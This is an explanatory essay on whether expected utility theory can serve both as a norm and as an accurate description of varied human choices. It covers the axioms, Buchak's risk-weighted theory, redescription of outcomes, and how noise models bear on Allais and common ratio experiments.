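# Can a normative decision theory also describe how different people actually choose?

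## What is expected utility theory, and what makes a theory of choice normative or descriptive?

Expected utility theory is a theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In its simplest form, a person assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the theory in 1738, and it became the dominant model of individual choice in economics in the mid-twentieth century (Moscati, *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*). Economists have used it both to say how a rational person ought to choose and to explain and predict how people do choose. People's choices often depart from the theory, and in different ways for different people, so decision theorists disagree about whether one theory can serve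 both purposes.

In symbols, suppose that option A leads to the results x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and that u(x) is the utility of a result. Then the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

One result has a higher utility than another when the person prefers it. Utility in this sense does not mean money, and most decision theorists today do not take it to mean pleasure either. The preference need not be selfish, since someone may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners.

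The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of Ann, who is about to take a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. With the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. Without it her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose Ben ranks the same three results in the same order, but with utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella gives him 4, and leaving it gives him 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it at home. Ann and Ben choose differently given the same forecast, but both conform to expected utility theory, so the fact that people choose differently is not evidence against it.

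### Norm, description and advice

A normative theory describes how people ought to choose, while a descriptive theory describes how they do choose and is tested by its predictions. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky argued for a third kind, prescriptive theory, which offers advice meant to help real people, with their limits, choose better.

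Under the normative theory, Ann ought to take her umbrella because doing so has the higher expected utility, 5 rather than 4, whether or not she actually takes it. To develop a descriptive theory, someone would watch what walkers do at each forecast. Perhaps they carry umbrellas mostly when it rained the day before. A theory that predicted this would be a good descriptive theory, even if yesterday's rain is a poor reason for carrying an umbrella today. Ann will not do sums at the front door, so a friend who wants to give her useful advice can work out once that she is better off with the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and tell her to remember that number. For Ben the number is two thirds. Bell and colleagues likewise argue that advice in general has to differ because people differ in their needs, abilities and emotions, and that for some people the best advice is to carry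 on as they are.

Bell and colleagues judge a descriptive model by how well it fits observed choices, a normative model by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people decide better. So an argument against a theory as a norm need not count against it as a description, or vice versa. They illustrate this with stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching at least one. Few people would accept a norm that let them pick the dominated gamble. But people sometimes do pick it, so a descriptive theory has to account for that choice, and an adviser has to look for ways to prevent it.

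An experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues also discuss, shows how far people's choices can depart from a normative theory. Patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Treatment A carried a 10% risk of death during treatment, compared with no risk for treatment B, but gave better odds of being alive after five years. Some participants saw the figures as survival rates and others saw the same figures as death rates. Treatment B was chosen by 37% of those shown survival rates and 61% of those shown death rates. The usual normative theory doesn't allow for this difference, because the information is identical, but a descriptive theory that left it out would be wrong about a large share of the choices. The obvious remedy for an adviser is to show both sets of figures together. When the researchers tried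 this, the answers were much closer to those of the death-rate group. Most participants who learned that their choices were inconsistent were inclined to change one of them, but were unsure which.

### The four axioms

The best-known justification for ranking options by a sum of products comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They started with preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and worked out the conditions those preferences must meet for the formula to fit them. Textbooks now state these conditions as four axioms. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

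Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy enough with two investment portfolios. It is much harder to say whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and someone who has no view does not satisfy completeness.

Transitivity means that if a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. The standard defence is the "money pump". Someone who has the first two preferences but prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff will swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She ends up with the holiday she started with and less money, and someone could offer her the same trades again.

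Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked worst, middle and best, there is some lottery between the worst and the best that the agent finds exactly as good as the middle one. This rules out any result so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Many people object that they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

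The independence axiom will matter most. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, not reverse the preference between them. If she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. She has the same chance of Cardiff either way, so Cardiff should not affect the comparison. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list this axiom. Małecka (2019) writes in *The normative decision theory in economics* that Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash each suggested it independently.

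### What the theorem proves

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a set of utilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her preferences fix these utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. We can't conclude from these utilities that Cardiff would please her more than it would please somebody else.

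The utilities in this result represent the person's preferences, and neither she nor anyone else needs to calculate them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one, and the same preferences also fit other representations, in which she does not maximise expected utility. Bell and colleagues go further and call it a "Platonic myth" that utilities already exist deep down in people for an analyst to uncover. In their experience, analyst and client have to build them bit by bit. This matters less for description than it might seem, because a theory can predict choices correctly without resembling anyone's thoughts.

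The theorem also does not prove that a rational person must obey the axioms. Someone who thinks a sensible person may violate the independence axiom can accept the proof and still reject expected utility theory as a norm.

Expected utility theory allows rational people to choose differently between the same two gambles, because their utility for money can differ. A riskier gamble pays $10,000 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while a safer one pays $4,900 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The average payments are $5,000 and $3,920, so a person whose utility equals the number of dollars takes the riskier gamble. Gabriel Cramer, a Swiss mathematician, thought that the satisfaction from money grows more slowly than the sum, and in 1728 he suggested the square root as a measure, as Moscati reports. On this measure $10,000 has utility 100 and $4,900 has utility 70, so the riskier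 gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the safer one 0.8 × 70 = 56. A person with this utility takes the safer gamble.

Suppose that a fair coin decides beforehand whether she gets to play. The chances of winning drop to 0.25 and 0.4, and the two options are worth 25 and 28 on Cramer's measure. The coin doesn't change their order, and it wouldn't for any other utilities, because it mixes each gamble with the same even chance of nothing. A person who strictly prefers the safer gamble without the coin and the long shot with it has preferences that no utilities can fit, and such choices do count against expected utility theory as a description.

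### Savage's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern include the probabilities in the description of each lottery, but people seldom know them when they make real choices. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply today. Economists call the case with known probabilities "risk" and her case "uncertainty".

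The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in 1954. In his version a person chooses between acts, and what an act leads to depends on the state of the world. The probabilities are her own degrees of belief, and her preferences reveal them. If she would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than stake the same prize on sunshine, she thinks rain more likely. Savage proved that when preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The formula has the same shape as before, with her personal probability for each state in place of the known one:

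U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

Here f is an act, s₁ and s₂ are states, and f(s₁) is the outcome of the act in state s₁. The sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, is closely related to independence. Under this principle, a person choosing between two acts ignores every state in which both have the same outcome.

To get this result, Savage had to assume preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. Critics have asked, for example, what act could bring everyone total bliss even in the state where a meteor wipes out the human race. The more important consequence for description is that people can differ in both their tastes and their beliefs and still conform to the theory. Two mountaineers with identical tastes may make different choices at base camp because only one of them expects a storm.

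### How economists have used the theory

By the early 1940s expected utility had few supporters left among economists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it, and at first some of its new supporters meant it as a description of how people choose. According to Małecka, Savage and Milton Friedman understood it that way when they used it in 1948 to explain how people take risks. Samuelson was then a severe critic. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, follows the letters that Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak exchanged between May and September 1950. By the end Samuelson had come to find the independence axiom compelling as a norm and had accepted the theory, while Savage had switched to defending it chiefly as a guide for people making decisions.

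In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais presented a choice problem on which participants' own answers contradicted expected utility theory. Some historians date a "normative turn" from about then, when economists responded to evidence that people don't choose as the theory describes by calling it a norm. Wade Hands has raised the possibility that this was a defensive move. Other historians, including Moscati, reply that economists had argued about the theory's status almost from the beginning. The letters of 1950 support this reply, since they show Samuelson and Savage already defending the theory as a norm. Allais objected to the switch because, if every choice that conflicts with the theory is irrational by definition, no choice can be evidence against it.

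In 1979, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory as a descriptive rival to expected utility theory, they wrote that economists still generally accepted expected utility as a normative model and widely applied it as a descriptive one. One reason for the descriptive use is an argument about markets set out by Bell and colleagues. If people strayed too far from the model, a few others would exploit them, and through learning the economy would settle near the state that the model predicts. This argument uses the theory's normative standing to support its use as a description. It has some force where people trade repeatedly for money, but very little where a patient chooses a treatment once.

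Małecka doubts that anyone has explained what makes expected utility theory normative. She argues that defining rational choice does not show that people ought to choose rationally. A theory of altruistic behaviour could likewise guide anyone who wanted to be altruistic, but nobody calls such a theory normative for that reason. Philosophers have mostly continued to treat expected utility as a norm. Moscati writes that in economics no rival has won the consensus that expected utility once had, and that it remains the primary model in finance and game theory.

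### What would the theory have to be accurate about?

"Accurate" can mean several things here. Expecting one utility function to fit everybody is too much to ask, as Ann and Ben show. A much weaker claim, that the theory is accurate about markets or averages, could hold even if few individuals fitted it. An intermediate claim is that each person has her own utilities and, where nobody states the odds, her own probabilities, and never takes an option with a lower expected utility than another available to her. One choice per person can hardly test this, because some utilities would justify either of the two gambles above. The test needs several connected choices by the same person. It also needs a stated range of choices, since someone might fit the theory when she bets small sums at known odds and violate it when she chooses a career or a treatment. The question is therefore for which people,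 and over what range of their choices, some set of utilities and probabilities fits everything they choose.

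## Could one theory in principle be both a norm and an accurate description?

The formula for expected utility is a norm or a description only when somebody uses it as one. Starting from arguments by the philosophers Isaac Levi and Hugh Mellor, Vareman (2008), in *Norms and descriptions*, looked for a feature that would make such theories normative or descriptive. He found no obvious one and concluded that people can use the same theory either way without making the theory itself normative or descriptive.

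If Ann leaves her umbrella at home when the theory prescribes taking it, someone using the theory as a norm will say she made a mistake, while someone using it as a description will look for a better theory or better estimates of her utilities. These two people would never disagree if everyone always chose as the theory prescribes.

One theory could be both a norm and an accurate description, because a norm requires only that people be able to break it, not that they actually do. In a town where every driver keeps to the left, "drive on the left" is a rule that drivers ought to follow and also an accurate description of the traffic. The philosopher Lara Buchak writes in *Decision Theory*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, that if nobody could violate expected utility theory, it would "lose its bite", since everyone would conform to it trivially. She adds that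 it would not be an interesting norm if people never seemed to violate it, which is a much milder complaint.

Buchak also distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. On the strict reading, a person ought to maximise the expectation of the utilities she actually has. On the lenient reading, she ought to choose so that some set of utilities fits all her choices. If Ann carried her umbrella only when Ben would, her choices would fit Ben's utilities and so satisfy the lenient reading. On the strict reading she would still be choosing wrongly, given how much she hates getting wet. This assumes that she has utilities apart from her choices, which many decision theorists deny. Only the lenient reading is equivalent to obeying the axioms and can be tested by choices alone.

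Some philosophers also use the theory in a way that Buchak calls interpretive. To work out what people believe and desire, Donald Davidson and David Lewis assumed that people act rationally given those beliefs and desires. Buchak imagines someone who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We would say that she finds carrying an umbrella only a moderate burden compared with getting wet, and that she slipped up once. The theory need only be roughly true of her for this purpose. Anyone forecasting her behaviour has to build predictable departures from the theory into the model, but an interpreter can treat them as failures to act on what she wants.

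### How much the theory allows

Two people can choose differently and both conform to expected utility theory. Suppose each can have either $45 for sure or a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. One person's utility is the square root of the number of dollars. For her, the $45 has a utility of about 6.7 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes the $45. The other person's utility equals the number of dollars. For him, the $45 has a utility of 45 and the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so he takes the gamble.

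If the sure $45 is option A and the gamble is option B, cutting both chances of winning to a fifth gives option C, a 20% chance of $45, and option D, a 10% chance of $100. As with the coin toss before Cramer's gambles, neither person's preference changes. The first person values C at 1.34 and D at 1, and so takes C, while the second values C at 9 and D at 10, and so takes D.

To see why this holds for everyone else, give nothing a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, and write v for the utility of $45. Then a person prefers

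A to B when v > 0.5

C to D when 0.2v > 0.1, which is again when v > 0.5

The same number determines both preferences, so anyone who prefers A must prefer C, and anyone who prefers B must prefer D. If v is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent both times and may choose either option. The theory allows either preference in the first choice, but that preference then fixes the one in the second.

### The argument from heterogeneity

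Someone facing both choices can make them in four ways: A with C, B with D, A with D, or B with C. Choosing A with D is the common ratio effect, and choosing B with C is its reverse. If all four occur, there seems to be an argument that no single theory can be both a norm and an accurate description of everyone's choices. The version below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

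1. Expected utility theory permits A with C and B with D, and forbids A with D and B with C.
2. Some people prefer A and D, while others prefer B and C.
3. A theory that is accurate about everyone must permit every pattern that somebody prefers.
4. A theory that permits all four patterns forbids nothing.
5. A norm must forbid something.
6. Therefore, any theory either misdescribes somebody or is not a norm.

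The claim about what expected utility forbids assumes that people believe the stated odds and that nothing about the outcomes matters to them except the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) spells out both assumptions for a closely related problem. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and trusts the smaller odds, but suspects that the "50%" gamble really pays out 40% of the time. She values B at 40, so she chooses A, the $45. She values D at 10 and C at 9, so she chooses D. Both choices maximise expected utility by her own beliefs. An experimenter can make her suspicion harder to hold by letting her draw the winning ticket herself, but it is harder to ensure that only the money matters to her.

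Experiments have to determine whether people really have the two forbidden preferences, separating settled preferences from slips. A single person who firmly prefers A and D is enough to make expected utility inaccurate as a description of everyone. If all violations were like hers, we could replace it with a theory that gives extra weight to certainty, permits A with D and forbids B with C. That theory would fit everyone and still forbid something. But it would not fit people who prefer B and C. So whether a single replacement can work depends more on the variety of the violations than on their number.

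The weakest claim in the argument is that a theory permitting all four patterns forbids nothing. It forbids nothing in these two choices, but it may forbid plenty elsewhere. Buchak's own proposal, risk-weighted expected utility, is an example. She thinks that people may reasonably differ in how they trade a chance of something good against the risk of something bad, as well as in their utilities and beliefs. In her theory each person has a function r that turns the probability of doing better into a weight. For a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, with nothing again at utility 0, the value is r(p) times the utility of the prize. A person then prefers

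A to B when v > r(0.5)

C to D when v > r(0.1)/r(0.2)

If the weights equal the probabilities, both right-hand sides are 0.5 and the theory reduces to expected utility. Otherwise, either side can be larger. Suppose two people both value money in proportion to its amount, so that v is 0.45. The first gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. She prefers A, because 0.45 is more than 0.4, and D, because 0.45 is less than 0.5. The second gives the same probabilities the weights 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5. He prefers B, because 0.45 is less than 0.5, and C, because 0.45 is more than 0.4.

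Both are still subject to a norm. Their weights must rise with the probability, so neither may prefer a 10% chance of $100 to a 20% chance of it. Each must also use the same weights in other choices. The first person values B at $40, so she must choose it over a sure $39. The theory permits all four patterns across a population, but once we know a person's utilities and weights, it permits that person only one. Expected utility works the same way, except that we need to know only v.

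Economists have built other theories that are looser than the standard one but can still be tested. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) describe a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which people choose in two stages. For example, someone choosing a restaurant first settles on a type, such as Mexican, and then picks her favourite of that type. Her choices may break the usual consistency conditions, but they must satisfy a weaker one, so an experiment can still refute the model.

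When a theory permits more patterns of choice, we learn less from each choice we observe. Under expected utility, seeing someone take A is enough to predict that she will take C. Under Buchak's theory, we would need to see several more choices to estimate her weights before we could predict anything about C and D. An adviser also has fewer grounds for telling anyone that her choices conflict. Cognitive limits are another possible reason to let a norm vary. Normative theories can either dismiss these limits as irrelevant or try to accommodate them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains. Resource-rational models accommodate them by taking into account the time and effort of thinking.

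So the argument from heterogeneity does not prove its conclusion, because a theory could permit all four patterns and still forbid other choices. It would be accurate about everyone if nobody made those other choices. But a defender of the argument can look for someone who does. Even Buchak's theory forbids choosing a dominated gamble, and people sometimes choose one. The more ways people depart from a norm, the more a single theory has to permit to cover them all, and the less useful it is for prediction or advice.

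### Redescribing the outcomes

We could also keep expected utility and say that the outcomes were wrongly described. Getting nothing from B may be worse than getting nothing from D, because a person who chose B could have had $45 for certain. Suppose again that someone values money in proportion to its amount, and that the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $45 is as bad for her as losing $20. Then B is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, which is less than 45, so she takes A. Choosing D doesn't mean turning down a sure prize, so D is still worth 10 and C 9, and she takes D. Her choices no longer conflict with the independence axiom, because getting nothing is now a different outcome in B than in D.

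People may care about fairness in a similar way. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin. The independence axiom implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as either of them. The parent's preference fits the theory if "the elder child gets the sweet after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the elder child gets the sweet".

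Sometimes it is clearly right to redescribe the outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle, but nothing is wrong with them. The philosopher John Broome has a similar case, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and staying at home to Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences are transitive if staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of climbing a mountain count as different outcomes.

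But the same trick works on any violation. Suppose that, for the person whose utility is the square root of the number of dollars, winning $100 after turning down a sure prize gives a thrill worth another 4 units of utility. B is then worth 0.5 × 14 = 7, which beats 6.7, so she takes B. She still takes C over D, so the reverse pattern fits the theory too. If we describe each outcome so finely that it includes whatever the person turned down, no outcome appears in two choices, so no two choices can conflict. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. The theory is no longer a norm, because nobody can break it. It is also useless as a description, because we can't predict anything about a person's next choice from her last one.

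In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that nobody can consistently hold the position he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. It holds that no preference is irrational on its own, but some combinations of preferences are, which is how expected utility theory treats tastes. Broome argues that unless rationality also rules out some individual preferences, every combination of actual choices becomes acceptable. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If it is not rational for Maurice to care which trip he turned down, staying at home is the same outcome in both cases, and his preferences are irrational.

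This restores the norm but makes the description less accurate, since people do care about things that Broome's rule might not let them care about. James Dreier and Philip Pettit offer rules that follow the person's own psychology. Dreier counts two outcomes as different if the person actually prefers one to the other, and Pettit does so if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because of how the two options are related. If Maurice simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational after all.

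Rules of this kind are better suited to prediction, and they still forbid some choices. But we can't apply them just by watching what people choose. Nobody can choose between staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of climbing a mountain, so we would have to ask Maurice how he compares them. Mamou objects that we might also ask the wrong question. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice, but does so because she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Asking her how she feels about staying at home would miss this reason. To be safe, we would have to ask about every such comparison. Mamou thinks instead that decision theory doesn't determine which descriptions are legitimate and needs a separate theory for that.

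Redescription is most convincing when it leads to new predictions. The woman who dreads regret values B at $40, so if the sure prize drops to $35 and her regret stays the same, she should take the gamble. If she doesn't, that account of her is wrong. But the theory being tested now includes regret as well as money, which adds a number to estimate for each person. Like Buchak's theory, it has gained accuracy by permitting more patterns of choice. Redescription also makes Savage's theorem harder to apply, because the theorem requires preferences even over acts that nobody could perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more an outcome's description mentions the alternatives, the more of these acts are nonsensical, such as one that guarantees "nothing, after taking a risk" to someone who has taken no risk.

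Some philosophers accept that no choice can conflict with expected utility theory. The encyclopedia cites Francesco Guala for the view that the theory is a principle for organising what we know about a person's desires and beliefs, not a standard she can pass or fail. That may be a good use for the theory, but it would then be neither a norm nor a testable description.

In his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that decision theory cannot guide, assess and predict choices all at once. In one of his examples, taken from Frederic Schick, a surgeon operating on a murderer values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although they are the same event. Buchak (2009) explains in a review of the book that if a person distinguishes two descriptions but ought not to, a norm should treat them as one outcome and a predictive theory should treat them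 as two. Bermúdez thinks Broome's rule doesn't help, because we would need to know which preferences are rational before we could apply it. Buchak is mostly convinced that no single version of the theory can do all three jobs, but less convinced by his further conclusion that no version can do any of them.

Bermúdez's argument needs only one surgeon, so it would apply even if everyone chose alike. But it assumes that the surgeon is wrong to distinguish the two descriptions. If he isn't wrong, the norm and the prediction can both treat the two descriptions as separate outcomes.

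### Does the theory only have to be right on average?

Economists often say that people choose "as if" they maximised expected utility. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. An expert billiards player doesn't work out the geometry of a shot, but we can predict his shots well by supposing that he does. Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody multiplies utilities by probabilities in her head, but it doesn't help the theory describe someone who chooses A with D. If money is all that matters to her and she believes the odds, she does not choose as if she maximised expected utility.

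The defence is stronger if the predictions are about markets rather than individuals. Don Ross, whose argument Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarise, grants that nobody is perfectly rational but says economic theory is mainly about markets as a whole. A theory might then be right about the total even if it is wrong about many people. Suppose two groups of 100 people each make both choices.

| Choices | Group 1 | Group 2 |
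|---|---|---|
| A with C | 40 | 40 |
| B with D | 20 | 20 |
| A with D | 20 | 35 |
| B with C | 20 | 5 |
| Total choosing A | 60 | 75 |
| Total choosing C | 60 | 45 |

In each group 40 people make a pair of choices that expected utility forbids. In group 1 the totals are the same as if everyone followed the theory, with 60 people having a v above 0.5 and 40 having a v below it. In group 2 no mixture of utilities can explain the totals (leaving aside people who are indifferent), because the theory requires the same number of people to choose A as choose C. The difference between those two numbers always equals the number choosing A with D minus the number choosing B with C. The theory therefore gets the totals right when opposite violations are equally common, however many there are. This means that differences between people can make the average easier to describe, even though they make it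 hard for one theory to describe every individual.

Careless mistakes cancel out only under certain conditions. If people name the price they would pay for a gamble, and are as likely to name too much as too little by the same amount, the average price will be about right. But when people choose between two options, mistakes can skew the totals. Suppose 80 people out of 100 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and everyone takes the wrong option a tenth of the time. On average, 72 + 2 = 74 people will take A, because more people prefer A and so more can take B by mistake. If everyone errs in the same direction, by overrating certain prizes for instance, averaging does not remove the error. In markets, people's influence depends on how much money they trade, so opposite mistakes cancel only if the people making them trade similar amounts.

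Even when a theory predicts the totals correctly, it describes the group, whereas as a norm it applies to each person. An economist who used the theory to predict that 60 people in group 1 would take the sure $45, and that 60 would take the 20% chance of $45, would be right both times. But an adviser who applied the theory to each person would find that 40 of them had made choices that conflicted with it.

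## Do the Allais choices show violations of the theory, or only noise?

Allais's problem consists of two choices. With the prizes in dollars, the first is between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B′: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and the second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

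Many people choose A and D. A 1% chance of nothing looks like a serious drawback next to a certain million, whereas an 11% chance hardly seems better than a 10% chance when the less likely prize is five times as large. But no utility function fits both answers. If nothing has a utility of 0, then

A over B′ means u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.1u($5m), so 0.11u($1m) > 0.1u($5m)

D over C means 0.1u($5m) > 0.11u($1m)

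The second line contradicts the first. Economists call this pattern the common consequence effect, because replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B′ into D. Allais thought the answers were perfectly reasonable, but the first question is whether people really have the preferences that the answers suggest.

Most of the recent argument is about the common ratio effect, which Allais also proposed. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky made standard in 1979, A is $3,000 for certain and B is an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and D, a 20% chance of $4,000. As with the earlier choices between $45 and $100, no utilities are consistent with choosing both A and D. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recall that 80%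 of the original participants chose A over B and 65% chose D over C. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% must have chosen both A and D.

Economists have repeated the experiment many times since. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) re-analysed 143 common ratio experiments from 39 articles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated that, on average, 67% of participants chose A and 48% chose C. A was more popular than C in 79% of the experiments. The common consequence effect is less consistent. In an earlier review of 81 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues found it in 38, the reverse effect in 16 and neither in 27.

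### How noise can imitate the effect

The proof that no utilities fit A with D assumes that a person has fixed preferences and always acts on them. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students the same choices eleven times each. The students picked the same option all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student switched at least once. Economists describe such behaviour with models of stochastic choice, which give the probability that a person takes each option.

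Suppose that a woman's underlying preferences obey expected utility theory, but that she sometimes slips. In a common model, called logistic, her probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference d between their expected utilities:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If A's expected utility is 1 unit higher than B's, she chooses A 73% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so C is better than D by only 0.25. She makes more mistakes when the difference is smaller, and chooses C only 56% of the time. She will therefore choose A with D 32% of the time (0.73 × 0.44), but B with C only 15% of the time (0.27 × 0.56). An experimenter who tested a hundred people like her would expect about 73 to choose A and 56 to choose C. That looks like a common ratio effect, even though all of them prefer A to B and C to D.

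If B is instead better than A by 1 unit, the same model predicts that 27% will choose A and 44% will choose C, which looks like the reverse effect. So this kind of noise produces the usual effect when most people prefer the sure prize, as they do with most of the prizes experimenters have chosen.

Noise can distort the results even more when people have different tastes. In a 2022 appendix to a study described below, McGranaghan and colleagues imagine a population in which two thirds prefer A and C and one third prefer B and D. The first group always picks A but chooses at random between C and D, while the second group makes no mistakes. Then two thirds of the population choose A and one third choose C. The majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one even though nobody's preferences violate expected utility.

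We can apply their calculations to Kahneman and Tversky's percentages from 1979. If everyone is at least as prone to error in the second choice as in the first, and nobody chooses against her own preference more than half the time, the share choosing C cannot fall below half the share choosing A. Since 80% chose A, the minimum is 40%, but only 35% chose C. If we allow some people to be more error-prone in the first choice, the minimum drops to 30%, and the result no longer contradicts the theory. So whether the most famous evidence for the effect counts against expected utility depends on what we assume about mistakes.

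### Which kind of noise?

The logistic model adds noise to the value of each option. In 2006, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different model, random expected utility, in which a person's utilities vary from one occasion to the next. She may feel more cautious on some mornings than on others, but she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given her utilities at the time.

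If $4,000 has a utility of 1 and $3,000 has a utility of v, she chooses A over B, and C over D, whenever v is above 0.8. If v is above 0.8 on 70% of occasions, she will choose A 70% of the time and C 70% of the time. She may still choose A and D, if v is above 0.8 for the first choice and below it for the second, but she is just as likely to choose B and C. When the two occasions are independent, each of these pairs has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. Under this model, a difference between the shares of people choosing A and C is evidence against expected utility after all.

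Echenique and Tserenjigmid think that random expected utility is the better way to add randomness to the theory. When noise is added separately to each option, the values a person acts on at any given moment almost never fit expected utility, and she may even choose a dominated gamble. In one of their examples, a sure $10 has a utility of 8, and a 90% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.8. Noise can raise or lower each value by up to 1, which is too little to close the gap of 2.8, so the person never takes the $10. If the chances of winning are both cut to a quarter, the gap shrinks to 0.7, and she takes the $10 option 21% of the time. In their view, anyone who assumes this kind of noise has already given up the independence axiom.

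Random expected utility translates the independence axiom faithfully into probabilities, but that doesn't make it a good description of how people make mistakes, because the axiom is about preferences and mistakes need not obey it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite over a century of experiments in which people make more errors when the things they are comparing are closer together. Random expected utility leaves this out. Dividing the chances by four brings the gambles closer together, but in the theory it doesn't change how often a person picks either one. The theory also implies that nobody ever chooses a dominated gamble, and people sometimes do.

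### Comparing shares and comparing majorities

The oldest test for the common ratio effect is whether the same share of people choose A as choose C. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this the weak test. It works if random expected utility is the right model, but it gives false positives if people make more mistakes when less is at stake, as the woman in the logistic example does.

They recommend a "strong test", which counts a result against expected utility only if the majority switches, for example if more than half choose A but fewer than half choose C. In the logistic example, 73% choose A and 56% choose C, so the strong test correctly shows no violation. Noise of this kind can shrink a majority but not reverse it, and they prove the same for a wide family of noise models, including random expected utility.

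By the strong test, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. About half are therefore compatible with expected utility by this test, but violations in the usual direction are about six times as common as violations in the other.

The proofs apply most directly to one person choosing repeatedly, or to a group with similar preferences. Most experiments instead ask each member of a mixed group once. McGranaghan and colleagues imagine such a group that would fail the strong test even though everyone's underlying preferences obey the theory. The test can also miss real violations. If 90% choose A and 60% choose C, the majority hasn't switched, but at least 30% of the group must have chosen both A and D.

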